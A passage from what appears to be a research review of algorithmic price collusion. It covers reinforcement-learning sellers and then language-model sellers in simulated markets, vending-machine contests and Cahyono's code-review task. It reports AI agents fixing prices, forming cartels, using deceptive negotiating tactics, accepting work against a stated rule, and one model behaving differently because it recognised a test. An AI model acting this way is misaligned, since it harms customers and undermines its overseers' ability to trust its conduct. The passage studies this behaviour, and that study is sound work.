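| Three sellers, 15 prices, one period of memory | 50,625 | 1,012,500 | 116 years |
| Two sellers, 15 prices, two periods of memory | 759,375 | 15,187,500 | 1,700 years |
| Two sellers, 100 prices, one period of memory | 1,000,000 | 20,000,000 | 2,300 years |

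These times are optimistic, because they assume that the sellers price at random throughout, and sellers cannot learn to collude while they do that.

A table also treats prices as unrelated labels, so a seller learns nothing about charging 1.74 from charging 1.70. If it tracked five possible levels of its own cost, it would have to learn everything five times. Few real pricing problems are small enough for such a program. If nobody had tried other kinds of learning, a forecaster could reasonably have set the simulations aside in 2020.

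### Deep Q-networks

Function approximation replaces the table with a formula that has adjustable weights. The formula takes the last prices as input and returns estimated values, and each new observation also shifts the estimates for nearby prices. The simplest version is linear, a weighted sum of features of the situation. *Collusion among autonomous pricing algorithms utilizing function approximation methods* used a linear version with eligibility traces, which give part of the credit for a profit to actions taken shortly before it. Its sellers kept prices above the competitive level, but a rival could often exploit them in the short term by undercutting them, a sign that they punished undercutting only weakly.

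Hettich used a deep Q-network, which estimates the values with a neural network. For two sellers, the network has 1,647 weights, about half the number of cells in the table. For three sellers, it needs only 32 more weights, while the table grows fifteenfold. The program stores its last 5,000 experiences and learns from random samples of them, so it can use each observation many times. It maximises average profit per period, with no discount factor.

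In 50 runs of 100,000 periods, two deep Q-network sellers at first drove profits down towards the Nash level. Profits began to rise after about 20,000 periods, and the profit gain Δ averaged 63% over the last 5,000. Hettich's own Q-learning sellers, which started from tables of zeros, reached 67% after a million periods. When Hettich forced one deep Q-network to charge the Nash price for a period, the other cut its price too, and both were nearly back to their old prices within five periods. The average learned strategy resembled win-stay-lose-shift.

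This result depends partly on settings that Hettich chose. With a small store of experiences, the same programs ended near the Nash price. Hettich searched over store sizes and learning rates and used a combination that gave profits comparable to Q-learning's. The results held under reasonable changes to that combination, but two firms that tune their software separately might not both arrive at one like it.

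Because the network is small, Hettich could also run markets with up to ten sellers. Δ fell to 30% with three sellers and below 20% with four, and collusion had disappeared by seven at the latest. Larger networks and five times as many periods made no significant difference. When each seller saw only the average, lowest and highest of last period's prices, Δ rose to 57% with three sellers, 36% with four and 27% with five. Sellers colluded more with less information, perhaps because they no longer had to separate real price cuts from small fluctuations.

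### Continuous prices and actor-critic learning

Frick used a more recent algorithm, average-reward soft actor-critic, which has two neural networks. The critic estimates how much profit a price will bring in a given situation. The actor turns the last prices into an average price and a spread, from which the program draws its next price. That price can be any value between the lowest and highest of the original fifteen. The algorithm also learns how much to experiment in each situation, so it can vary its prices less where it has already found prices that work.

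Frick ran 100 simulations of 50,000 periods each. Final Δ ranged from 10% to 60% and averaged about 30%, well below the 63% of the deep Q-networks. That average is also below the roughly 50% that two sellers would earn by picking at random from the original list of prices.

To test for punishment, Frick froze the strategies and forced each seller in turn to undercut its rival for one period. The cut lost money in 36% of cases. In those cases the rival responded by cutting its own price, and both prices climbed back step by step. In one representative run, however, a large enough cut left both sellers permanently near the Nash price.

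The 36% is weaker evidence than it looks. 41% of cuts lost money after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the Nash level. At the Nash price, a cut loses money even if the rival never reacts, so passing this test shows punishment only when prices are high. Frick finds that sellers who passed it tended to earn higher profits, but the correlation is only 0.20.

Frick also reports that most of the profitable cuts gained very little, typically hundredths of a percent. The gains are this small largely because they were averaged over 100 periods. Suppose both sellers charge 1.56, which gives a Δ of about 30%. By the demand formula, a seller that cuts its price to 1.51 for one period earns about 0.9% more in that period if its rival doesn't react. Averaged over 100 periods, that gain is 0.009%. The measured gain would therefore be tiny even if the rival never punished the cut, and a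 seller that undercut such a rival in every period would keep the full 0.9%. Frick did repeat the cut for five periods, and 83% of the cuts that had lost money over one period still lost money.

Prices rose fastest with proximal policy optimisation, an algorithm that Frick mentions only in passing. It reached a Δ above 80% in around 5,000 periods, or about seven months of hourly repricing. Its sellers charged high prices whatever their rivals did, so there was no punishment for undercutting. This is uncomfortable for a forecaster, because customers would pay more within a year even though prices stay high only because neither seller has learned to undercut. The algorithm in Frick's simulations that sometimes learned to punish took much longer, the equivalent of about six years at hourly repricing.

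*Beyond Human Intervention (2025)* adds a seller that also learns to model its rivals' behaviour directly. The paper argues that slightly more complex algorithms of this kind can overcome common objections to the viability of algorithmic collusion in real life.

### Random demand, changing costs and limited stock

Hettich and Frick kept the baseline market, in which demand and costs never vary. Den Boer and colleagues consider random demand a minimum condition for any claim about practical collusion. They also require that firms not know the demand function in advance. The original sellers did not meet this second condition, because computing their starting tables required knowing the profits at every pair of prices.

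Randomness has two opposing effects on collusion. It makes punishment harder to target, because a seller whose sales drop may not be able to tell whether its rival cut the price or customers stayed at home. But random profits also make it harder to discover that a lower price would be more profitable. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (Xu and Zhao, 2026) cites a study of simulated financial markets by Colliard and colleagues in which added uncertainty made it even harder for the programs to learn the competitive outcome. Both effects appeared in Dou and colleagues' market, where more random trading ended the speculators' use of price triggers and strengthened their learning bias.

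In Calvano and colleagues' test, random swings in demand lowered Δ only modestly, but the sellers could still see each other's prices, so they didn't have to guess who had cut them. Forecasters should therefore not count random demand as protection for customers unless sellers also can't see their rivals' prices, which they usually can online.

Many real products also have a last day of sale. Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2025), in *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, study learned collusion in such markets when stock is limited, as with airline tickets. On the last day a seller has no later sales with which to punish a rival, so standard theory predicts competitive prices that day, then on the day before, and so on back to the first. Programs that learn by trial and error do not reason backwards in this way, so they may not arrive at competitive prices.

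### How slowly mistaken high prices decay

Some sellers charge high prices without any means of punishing a rival, because they have not learned to undercut. Xu and Zhao prove that more learning corrects this in a class of games where the cheaper seller takes all the customers and the pricing programs remember no past prices. In their model, the programs experiment at a small constant rate forever. As that rate approaches zero, the programs spend nearly all their time at the Nash price.

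The time this takes, however, grows faster than exponentially with the discount factor, δ, because the Q-learning update adds the discounted value of the best price to what the seller has just earned. Suppose the best entry in a seller's table is 6.75 and δ is 0.95. If the seller tries another price and earns nothing, the update still moves that price's entry towards 0 + 0.95 × 6.75, or 6.41. The price that earned nothing then looks only 5% worse than the best one, and at δ = 0.99 it would look only 1% worse.

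These inflated estimates interrupt the undercutting. The sellers undercut each other until one reaches a price whose profit is too small to support its estimate. That estimate then falls, and both sellers jump back to higher prices. Each round lowers an inflated estimate and so brings the sellers closer to the Nash price, but random trials of unprofitable prices raise the estimates again.

Xu and Zhao model the result as a random walk that ends at the Nash price. The expected time to get there grows in proportion to the number of steps if the walk tends towards that price, but exponentially if it tends away. A walk of 20 steps takes about 90 moves on average when 60% of moves are forward, and about 50,000 when 40% are. When both sellers experiment at random, the walk almost always tends away from the Nash price. Stopping just one of them from trying unprofitable prices reverses this tendency.

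Slow learning makes it doubtful that sellers will discover punishment strategies while a product is still on sale, or that sellers who overprice by mistake will correct themselves in that time.

### Training before use

Den Boer and colleagues doubt that a firm could avoid the wait by training its software in a simulated market and then deploying the finished strategy. Their reason is that the simulation needs a demand function, and a firm can only learn about its customers from real sales. Nobody can write down a market's rules in the way that lets a program master a board game by playing against itself.

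Even if the firm has a good estimate of demand, its software will meet a rival that it did not train with. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, tested this with Q-learning sellers in a market based on Calvano and colleagues'. They trained many pairs separately, at several cost levels, until the strategies stopped changing, which took over two million periods on average. The sellers reached a Δ between 70% and 87%. In the markets with the highest costs, most of the allowed prices brought less than the Nash profit, so a price list weighted towards high prices cannot explain those results.

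Eschenbaum and colleagues then split up the pairs and matched each seller with one from another session that had trained in an identical market, with only the random draws different. With the strategies frozen, average profits fell to about the Nash level and stayed there even when the sellers kept playing until their prices settled into a pattern again.

The two-price market shows how this can happen. Two win-stay-lose-shift sellers return to the high price from any starting point, and two grim-trigger sellers keep to the high price as long as neither has cut. If one of each is paired just after a price cut, both start at the low price. The win-stay-lose-shift seller goes back up because the prices match, but the grim-trigger seller stays low forever. The first seller then alternates between the high price and the low one and earns 0.1705 on average, while the other earns 0.2954. Their joint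 Δ is about 9%. They fail to keep prices high together only because they have not learned the same way to return to the high price after a punishment.

Eschenbaum and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale. Pairs that had settled on the same high price punished price cuts differently, and mixed pairs often ended in outcomes that neither seller had reached in training. The strategies had overfitted, meaning they relied on details of one partner.

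In a second test, the new partner also had different costs, and Δ fell by 72% on average. Not all of the remaining 28% reflects collusion, since the higher values came mainly from the lower-cost seller earning more at its rival's expense.

### Ways to recover after a change of rival

When Eschenbaum and colleagues let both sellers keep learning but not experiment at random, profits were somewhat above the Nash level within the first 1,000 periods and eventually returned to a fairly high level. The recovery again took so many periods that the researchers think it unlikely to be feasible in a real market.

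Real firms would probably not update their software at the same time. If one retrained its program while the other left its own unchanged, the outcome could be quite different, because a program that learns against a fixed strategy has a stable target and may find ways to exploit it. Frick suggests future work on a related case, in which a trained seller continues to learn against one starting from scratch.

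The closest evidence comes from Hettich, who had a deep Q-network compete against a Q-learning seller, both starting untrained. Over 100,000 periods, the deep Q-network learned much faster, undercut its rival and earned more than the monopoly profit, while the Q-learning seller earned about the Nash profit. Over a million periods, the slower seller caught up and both ended with collusive prices. A difference in learning speed can therefore keep prices low for years before its effect disappears.

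Eschenbaum and colleagues also got high prices to survive a change of partner by letting each seller see only its own last price, not its rival's. The sellers reached high prices in some of the markets, mainly those with higher costs, and prices stayed practically the same when the partners changed. The researchers call this robust collusion, but it does not meet Harrington's definition, because a seller with a frozen strategy that cannot see its rival's price cannot punish a price cut. The high price is robust against other sellers with the same restriction, but a rival that looked for a better price could take advantage of it.

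The researchers infer that regulators should watch for firms that coordinate the design of their software. Hettich sees a particular risk if many sellers in a market use the same outside supplier of pricing software. The rematching test suggests that a shared supplier is not enough by itself, because the separated partners all ran the same algorithm with the same settings. The supplier would have to train its customers' programs together or restrict the information available to them.

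### A rival that uses Exp3

A competitor might also choose a different algorithm. Den Boer and colleagues argue that this choice is itself a game. Even if two firms would both do well with Q-learning, neither has a reason to adopt it if the other can profit by using another algorithm.

Their example is Exp3, a well-known and simple algorithm with no memory of past prices. It keeps an estimated total reward for each price and chooses prices with probabilities that rise exponentially with those totals. When it tries a price that it rarely charges, it gives the result extra weight to make up for the missing trials. Whatever the rival does, Exp3 comes with a limit on its regret, the difference between what it earned and what the best single price would have earned against the same rival prices. If the largest possible profit per period is 1 and there are m prices, the discounted regret is at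 most

2 × √(δ² / (1 − δ²) × log m)

With fifteen prices and δ = 0.9999, the limit is about 233, roughly 2% of the largest possible total. At δ = 0.95, it is more than half of the largest possible total, so it guarantees very little.

Den Boer and colleagues played the two algorithms against each other over the effective time horizon. This table shows the discounted profit of the firm named first, on the same scale as Δ, for δ = 0.9999.

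| Own program | Rival's program | Original price list | List centred on the Nash price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Q-learning | 0.49 | −0.42 |
| Exp3 | Q-learning | 0.62 | −0.21 |
| Q-learning | Exp3 | 0.26 | −0.30 |
| Exp3 | Exp3 | 0.37 | −0.06 |

With either list, a firm does better with Exp3 whichever program its rival runs. On the original list this is a prisoner's dilemma, because both firms would do better if both stayed with Q-learning. On the centred list, both do better with Exp3. At δ = 0.95, by contrast, all four results on the original list lie between 0.48 and 0.50, because neither program has time to learn much.

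On the original list, the test covers about 84,500 periods, and at the end a Q-learning seller with the original settings still picks its price at random 71% of the time. Exp3 was therefore mostly exploiting a rival that was still experimenting, and the test does not show that it would beat a trained colluder. The risk of being exploited while experimenting is a good reason not to run Q-learning live in a real shop, but a seller that had finished training might respond to Exp3 by cutting its price. Den Boer and colleagues do point out that a rival could exploit even a fully trained win-stay-lose-shift seller by alternating between always undercutting and playing along, in a proportion that leaves the seller with no reason to change.

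A fixed rule may be an easier rival than another learning program. Hettich added a third seller that always charged the lowest price of the previous period, a strategy that earlier research found was popular on Amazon. The two deep Q-networks still reached a Δ of 73%. A fixed rule is predictable, so the learning sellers can treat it as part of the market. This rule also matches every price cut, which helps keep prices up. A rule that always went one cent below the lowest price might have a very different effect.

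### Which changes collusion survived

| Change | Result | Did collusion survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-networks (Hettich) | Δ of 63% within 100,000 periods | Yes, with punishment on average |
| Soft actor-critic, continuous prices (Frick) | Δ of about 30% after 50,000 periods | In some runs; 36% of price cuts lost money |
| Three sellers | Δ of 30% (Hettich) and 25% (Frick) | Partly |
| Seven or more sellers (Hettich) | Δ near zero | No |
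| Third seller follows a matching rule (Hettich) | Δ of 73% for the two learning sellers | High prices did; no separate test for punishment |
| Random demand, visible prices (Calvano and colleagues) | Δ of 70% | Largely |
| Rival learns more slowly (Hettich) | Faster seller exploits it | Not at first; yes after a million periods |
| New rival, frozen strategies (Eschenbaum and colleagues) | Profits near the Nash level | No |
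| New rival with different costs (Eschenbaum and colleagues) | Δ falls by 72% | Mostly not |
| New rival, both continue to learn (Eschenbaum and colleagues) | Profits recover | Yes, but very slowly |
| New rival, sellers see only their own price (Eschenbaum and colleagues) | High prices persist in some markets | High prices did, without punishment |
| No memory, endless experimentation (Xu and Zhao) | Prices fall to the Nash level | No, but the fall can be extremely slow |

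Newer algorithms largely overcome the objection about size. A network with fewer than 2,000 weights can replace a table with tens of thousands of cells, and actor-critic sellers can use any price in a range. Newer algorithms also partly overcome the objection about speed, since learning time has dropped from around a million periods to 50,000 or fewer. With hourly repricing, 50,000 periods still take several years, much longer than the average Amazon product stays on sale. Language models may avoid this delay entirely because they are already trained before they start setting prices.

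The objection about unfamiliar rivals still stands, because Frick tested sellers with the partner they had learned with and left rematching them with new partners to future research. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) design a test of such encounters, a game among pretrained pricing strategies that can keep adapting once they meet their rivals.

A firm could also deliberately build software that copes with unfamiliar rivals. Den Boer and colleagues think it would need one part that learns to collude, another that competes, and a switch that determines which is more profitable against the current rival. They cite two papers, by Meylahn and den Boer and by Loots and den Boer, as demonstrations that such algorithms are possible. But algorithms designed for this purpose are weak evidence about two retailers who install ordinary learning software. If those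 retailers buy from different suppliers and reprice once a day, learned punishment is very unlikely to raise their prices within a few years. The simulations give more reason to worry if the retailers reprice every few minutes, or if one supplier has trained both programs together. In either case, there is a risk that the software raises prices by mistake, because that doesn't require the programs to share a method of punishment.

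## Language models as sellers in simulated markets

A language model starts with some general information about prices. When Fish and colleagues asked model sellers that had seen no market data whether pricing below a competitor usually sells more, the answer was always yes. When GPT-4 was the only seller in a market, it took at most 100 periods to come within about 1% of the maximum possible profit.

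In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran markets with four language-model sellers. Most of the markets that settled did so within about 30 periods. At one price change a day, that would take about a month, while the quickest of Calvano and colleagues' sessions would take about 1,100 years.

Much of this speed comes from starting high. In the first period, before they had any history, all 220 of Lee's Gemini sellers charged 3.00 and all 220 Claude sellers charged 2.50, both above the monopoly price of 2.05. Customers therefore overpay from the start, and the open question is how far prices fall. The prompt allowed prices from 0 to 5, so Claude's opening price was the midpoint. Lee did not vary this range, so the experiment does not rule out a version of den Boer and colleagues' objection that early profits depend on which prices the owner allows.

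### Two GPT-4 sellers

Fish and colleagues ran their main experiment in December 2023 and January 2024. They first tested five models as single sellers and kept GPT-4, the only one that found the monopoly price. Then they put two GPT-4 sellers into Calvano and colleagues' duopoly and ran it 21 times with each of two prompts. GPT-4 is long out of date, but later researchers have reused the design.

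Both prompts encouraged the seller to explore different strategies. The first, P1, added a warning not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The second, P2, permitted risky or aggressive experiments and added that pricing below the competitor typically increases sales. Neither prompt mentioned collusion, and the sellers were not told whether their competitor was a computer.

Prices ended above the Nash price with both prompts. With P2, the average price over the last 50 periods was 1.69, and average profits corresponded to a Δ of about 0.55. With P1, prices were much higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level.

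Fish and colleagues then varied the setting. Telling P2 sellers to prefer earlier profit to later profit barely changed prices (1.685 against 1.689), although in theory impatience makes collusion harder. Prices also stayed high when one product was better than the other and when demand varied at random. But the random demand was a mild test, because under the demand formula it changed sales by less than 3% at a price of 1.70. When a P1 seller competed with a P2 seller, both still priced above the Nash level, but the P2 seller charged less and earned more.

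### The fear of price wars

Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the sellers' written plans mention a price war. Of those, 221 are closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one, and P1 sellers wrote about 60% of the 221.

A model's stated reasons may not drive its prices, so Fish and colleagues tested the link directly. They reset runs to an early period, replaced a seller's plans with a sentence warning against a price war, and had the model choose a price again. The average price rose by 0.039, about 9% of the distance between the Nash and monopoly prices. The reset also erased the seller's other notes, which could have changed the price by itself. But erasing the same notes and inserting sentences in favour of undercutting lowered the price by 0.038. Since both tests erased the same notes, the 0.077 difference between their results must come from the inserted sentences.

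It is less clear that rivals would start the price war these sellers avoid. Fish and colleagues estimated how sellers reacted to each other in the last 200 periods. When its competitor's price was ten cents lower, a P1 seller lowered its own next price by about one cent on average, and roughly half of that carried over to the following period. Under the demand formula, a seller that undercut the monopoly price for one period would gain 0.074 and then lose only about 0.026 from a reaction of this size.

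A large price cut might provoke a stronger reaction than the small price changes in ordinary play. Forcing a large cut, as Calvano and colleagues did with their Q-learning sellers, would show whether it does, but Fish and colleagues' estimates come only from ordinary play. If the weak reaction is typical, the language-model sellers keep prices high because they expect a punishment that would not come, and the high price lasts only until one of them tries undercutting.

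### Markets that mix four models

Lee's experiment, from September 2026, is a better guide to a market in which competitors buy their models from different providers. Each seller ran on the cheapest model from one of four providers: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano or DeepSeek's Flash. Lee set reasoning, the text a model produces before it answers, to the lowest level each provider allowed. The prompt was a shortened version of P1 with the last 20 periods of history.

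With four sellers, the Nash price falls to 1.33 and the monopoly price rises to 2.05. Lee ran each of 11 mixes of models 20 times, with 200 periods per run. The table shows averages over the last 50 periods. A run counts as settled if any seller changed its price in at most five of those 50 periods.

| Sellers | Δ | Average price | Settled runs (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
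| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

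In the uniform markets, Claude sellers usually agreed on a single price within 10 to 15 periods and stayed there. In half of the DeepSeek markets, prices fell in one-cent steps to near the Nash price. In 14 of the 20 GPT markets, prices drifted so far above the monopoly price that customers stopped buying, so GPT's negative Δ should not be read as a sign of fierce competition.

Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. Δ averaged 0.31 across mixed markets and 0.40 across uniform ones, but the difference is not statistically significant. Markets with Gemini tended to end up higher than the average of the uniform markets for the same models, probably because Gemini opened highest. Markets with Claude but not Gemini tended to end up lower. These patterns are tentative because, after correction for the number of comparisons, only the market with one seller of each kind differed significantly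 from its uniform counterparts, and only on one of Lee's two tests.

This differs from the result for Q-learning sellers, which mostly stopped colluding when Eschenbaum and colleagues gave them unfamiliar partners. Lee also describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which two language-model firms chose quantities. Pairs of models from different providers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. If the two retailers in the earlier example buy language-model pricing from different suppliers, that alone gives their customers little protection.

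Sellers that led prices upwards earned less than those that followed. In the markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and had a Δ of 0.59, while DeepSeek charged 1.79 and had a Δ of 0.87. After period 30, Gemini sellers lowered their price after only 22% of new undercuts, and Claude sellers did so after 18%.

Because rivals retaliate so little, a more aggressive seller could earn much more. According to Lee, a seller that charges 1.50 while its three rivals hold the monopoly price earns 0.34 per period instead of 0.20. The high prices in these markets therefore look closer to what Chica and colleagues call naive collusion than to a system of punishments.

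An owner might replace a price leader that earns less than its followers. But Gemini's 0.59 is much higher than the 0.24 that sellers earned when all four used DeepSeek, so the Gemini owners would lose if they all switched. Lee ran no markets in which three sellers used one model and the fourth used another, so it is unknown whether one owner would gain by switching alone.

### When the reward stops or a partner leaves

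In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested whether collusion between language models continues after its cause is removed, using a task other than pricing. Two agents each check a piece of code for bugs, then accept or reject the other's work. A rule allows them to accept only on the basis of the complete log of that work, but the log never fits into the 200-character messages they can send, so an agent that follows the rule must reject. However, the agents earn points when their verdict matches the true quality of the work, so accepting usually earns points. Cahyono counts an episode as collusive if both agents accept.

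For each of three models, Cahyono saved 15 pairs just after their second joint acceptance and then resumed the same pairs under different conditions.

| Condition | What the figure measures | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | Episodes in which both accept | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | Episodes in which both accept | 78% | 100% | 100% |
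| Reward stops, agents told | Episodes in which both accept | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| One agent replaced, no reward | Verdicts in which the remaining agent accepts | 73% | 99% | 56% |
| One agent replaced, no reward | Verdicts in which the newcomer accepts | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | Runs in which the pair colludes again within five episodes | 50% | 100% | 87% |

Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded, so the reward was necessary to start collusion but not to continue it. With the reward still running, a pair with one experienced colluder also returned to collusion more often than two fresh agents started colluding, except with DeepSeek, where every pair colluded. Fresh pairs colluded within five episodes in 13% of GPT-6-Luna runs and 27% of Gemini runs. Wiping both agents' memory when the reward stopped ended collusion in every pair.

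These rates probably overstate how persistent collusion would be in a market. Cahyono used only pairs that had begun to collude within ten episodes. In a smaller test with GPT-6-Luna on database questions, telling the agents that the reward had stopped almost ended the collusion, which occurred in 1 of 25 episodes. The task also gives agents no incentive to undercut each other, since they lose nothing by accepting a partner's work.

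Cahyono piloted a pricing version with GPT-6-Luna in Fish and colleagues' duopoly. In three markets that had reached collusive prices, both sellers stayed in the collusive range for all 30 later periods when neither was replaced. When Cahyono replaced one seller, both were in that range in only 9 of 30 periods. The new sellers opened near the price ceiling stated in their prompt, so prices left the collusive range by rising above it. Cahyono concluded that the pilot was not a usable test of persistence.

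### Vending machines that can email each other

In the markets studied by Fish and colleagues and by Lee, sellers could communicate only through prices. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation built by the AI testing company Andon Labs, agents run competing vending machines at one location for a simulated year and can email, trade with and pay one another. Andon Labs prompts each agent to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance at the end of the year.

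In a July 2026 round, GPT-5.6 Sol competed against Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. All three paid $1.50 per drink. Reece (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum selling price of $2.15 and, when the others agreed, cut its own price to $2.14. TechFeed gives the final balances as about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) gives a figure of $11,182 for Opus 5, which appears to be its average from separate runs without competitors.

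An agreed minimum price is explicit collusion, so it provides little evidence about tacit collusion. It is relevant to any agent that can send messages to its owner's competitors. The two retailers can avoid this risk by not letting their pricing software message competitors.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In other business simulations that Andon Labs ran internally, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8.

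### Sensitivity to the prompt

Language models bring new reasons to doubt that results will transfer. The best documented is that results depend on the wording of the prompt. P1 and P2 differed by only two sentences, which changed both prices and profits. The effect was even larger in auctions, where Fish and colleagues had two bidders compete repeatedly for an item. Bidders told in their prompt that lower winning bids bring higher profits kept 11.5% of the item's value as profit, while those told that higher bids win more often kept 0.6%, which means collusion had practically disappeared.

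To find out how typical wording affects prices, researchers would have to test a large sample of the instructions that merchants give to their pricing software. Fish and colleagues instead wrote their own prompts, and Lee used a single prompt, derived from the version that had produced the higher prices. A forecaster who relies on Lee's numbers may therefore start with an estimate that is too high.

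According to Lee, a prohibition written into the prompt did not reduce collusion in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' experiment, but an outside enforcement mechanism did. Asking the model is no safeguard either. Fish and colleagues received an assurance from GPT-4 that it would not help them collude with other sellers.

The "whatever it takes" instruction in Vending-Bench is much stronger than anything in P1 or P2, and a shop would be unwise to use it. Running the same contest with an ordinary business instruction would show how much of the cartel behaviour depends on the stronger wording. Andon Labs' reports on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 don't include this comparison.

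### Model versions and price tiers

Firms replace their models often, so a result about one model may be out of date before a forecast comes due. Fish and colleagues checked for this in February 2026 by rerunning P1 with GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting. The average price was 1.79, and average profits corresponded to a Δ of about 0.43, which is lower than for GPT-4 but still far above the Nash level. In Cahyono's pilot, GPT-6-Luna reached collusive prices in three of five markets within 23 periods and stayed above the monopoly price in the other two. High prices in this duopoly have therefore lasted through three generations of OpenAI models.

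GPT-5 nano, OpenAI's cheapest model, behaved quite differently in Lee's markets, where it drifted without settling. Its plans contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay close to its rivals' prices. The difference could come from the model's size, the minimal reasoning, the shorter prompt or the two additional sellers. Running Lee's 11 mixes with the providers' best models and with reasoning switched on would separate these explanations. Lee leaves larger models to future work and expects the ranking of the four models to change.

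The behavior of Anthropic's models has also shifted back and forth between versions. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel in the vending-machine contest. According to Andon Labs, Opus 4.8 largely dropped its predecessors' deceptive negotiating tactics, but Fable 5 used them again. Extrapolating a trend from a few releases is therefore risky. A forecast for next spring needs a test of the models on sale then, and since Lee's runs took about six hours in total, someone could repeat them for every major release.

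### Games the model may know from training

Fish and colleagues borrowed a duopoly that is one of the most studied settings in this field and is described in public papers. They think it plausible that language models price as they do partly because their training data includes academic papers and court cases on collusion. Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek sellers used words such as "collude" or "collusion" in their notes in 21% to 34% of periods, although Lee's prompt did not mention coordination.

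Such knowledge could affect transfer in two ways. If a model has learned from its reading that price wars are bad for business, it will apply that lesson in a real shop too. If it recognises the experiment itself, it may behave differently than it would in real use. Some of Opus 4.8's reasoning in the vending simulation showed this kind of recognition. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs quotes the model declining to collude because doing so was "risky and probably against the rules", and reports that it considered what punishments the simulation might contain. Recognition made this model more cautious, so its good behaviour might not carry over to a real business.

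Disguising the market would help to separate the two. Fish and colleagues partly disguised theirs by multiplying all prices by 1, 3.2 or 10, so that they did not always match the published ones, and by withholding the demand formula from the sellers. A stricter test would use an unfamiliar demand curve and a product with realistic costs. The most direct test would compare two models that differ only in whether their training data included texts on collusion. Neither Fish and colleagues nor Lee reports either test. Fish and colleagues note that tracing a model's behaviour to particular training documents is an unsolved problem.

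### Small numbers of runs

Fish and colleagues ran each prompt 21 times, and Lee ran each mix 20 times. Each run produces hundreds of prices, but they depend so strongly on one another that Lee counts a whole run as one observation. An outcome that never appears in 20 runs could still have a true frequency of up to about 16%.

Lee collected the runs in two batches of ten, and some averages were unstable across batches. Four DeepSeek sellers had a Δ of 0.04 in the first batch and 0.43 in the second. For two Gemini and two GPT sellers, Δ went from 0.05 to 0.65. Lee declines to interpret the result for the Gemini and GPT mix. A change at one of the providers between the two days could also explain the difference.

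The vending results rest on even less data. The July contest had only one round, and even if Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were equally prone to form cartels, a gap as large as 9 of 12 runs against 4 of 12 would appear about one time in ten. More runs would settle this. They are easy to produce in a pricing game but costly in the vending simulation, where a single run uses 60 to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model processes), according to TechFeed. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* lists scores averaged over only five runs per model.

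### Markets without entrants or managers

In the runs by Fish and colleagues and by Lee, the number of sellers stayed fixed and no person could overrule a price. Both features keep high prices in place, but human review would probably remove only some kinds of high price.

In four of Lee's 20 uniform Gemini markets, all the sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00. By the demand formula, each sold 93% less than it would have at the Nash price and earned less than half as much. The sellers' notes described this as a stable, cooperative equilibrium. A manager who saw the sales figures would very likely step in. In the uniform Claude markets, prices were about 1.91 and profits were far above the competitive level, so a manager would have no reason to complain.

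To test the effect of review, researchers could show the sales and profits to a person every few weeks and let that person change the price or the prompt. Neither Fish and colleagues nor Lee did this, although other researchers have let agents trade real goods for people. To test the effect of entry, researchers could add a seller that charges 1.50 to a settled market and see whether the others lower their prices or keep losing customers. Cahyono's pilot is the closest to this, but its newcomers replaced an existing seller and started with high prices. Lee found that settled sellers respond to only about one undercut in five. This suggests that a cheap entrant would take a large share of the customers, and that those who stayed with the old sellers would keep paying the high price for some time.

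## Simulated societies and shared workspaces of language-model agents

In the pricing experiments, language models stood in for software that a firm might use. In many other simulations they stand in for people, such as voters, patients or the residents of a small town. A model that replaces a person must decide as that person would. A model studied as an AI system doesn't have to resemble a person, but it must resemble the deployed agent and work with similar tools, permissions and other agents. How closely simulated agents resemble people may therefore have little to do with how well they predict the behaviour of deployed software.

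### Believable towns

*Generative Agents* (Park et al., 2023) made the use of stand-ins famous with a simulated town of 25 residents, each run by a language model. Software stored what each resident had seen and done, scored those memories by importance, and regularly had the model draw broader conclusions from them. The residents kept daily routines, formed relationships and spread the news of a Valentine's Day party that the researchers had suggested to only one of them.

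Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) report in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that Park's group tested the design by asking human raters how believable the residents were, compared with simpler versions and with human-written responses. High ratings show that a transcript reads well, but a real person in the same position might still have acted differently. Larooij and Törnberg's 2025 review of such simulations found that many studies relied on believability alone.

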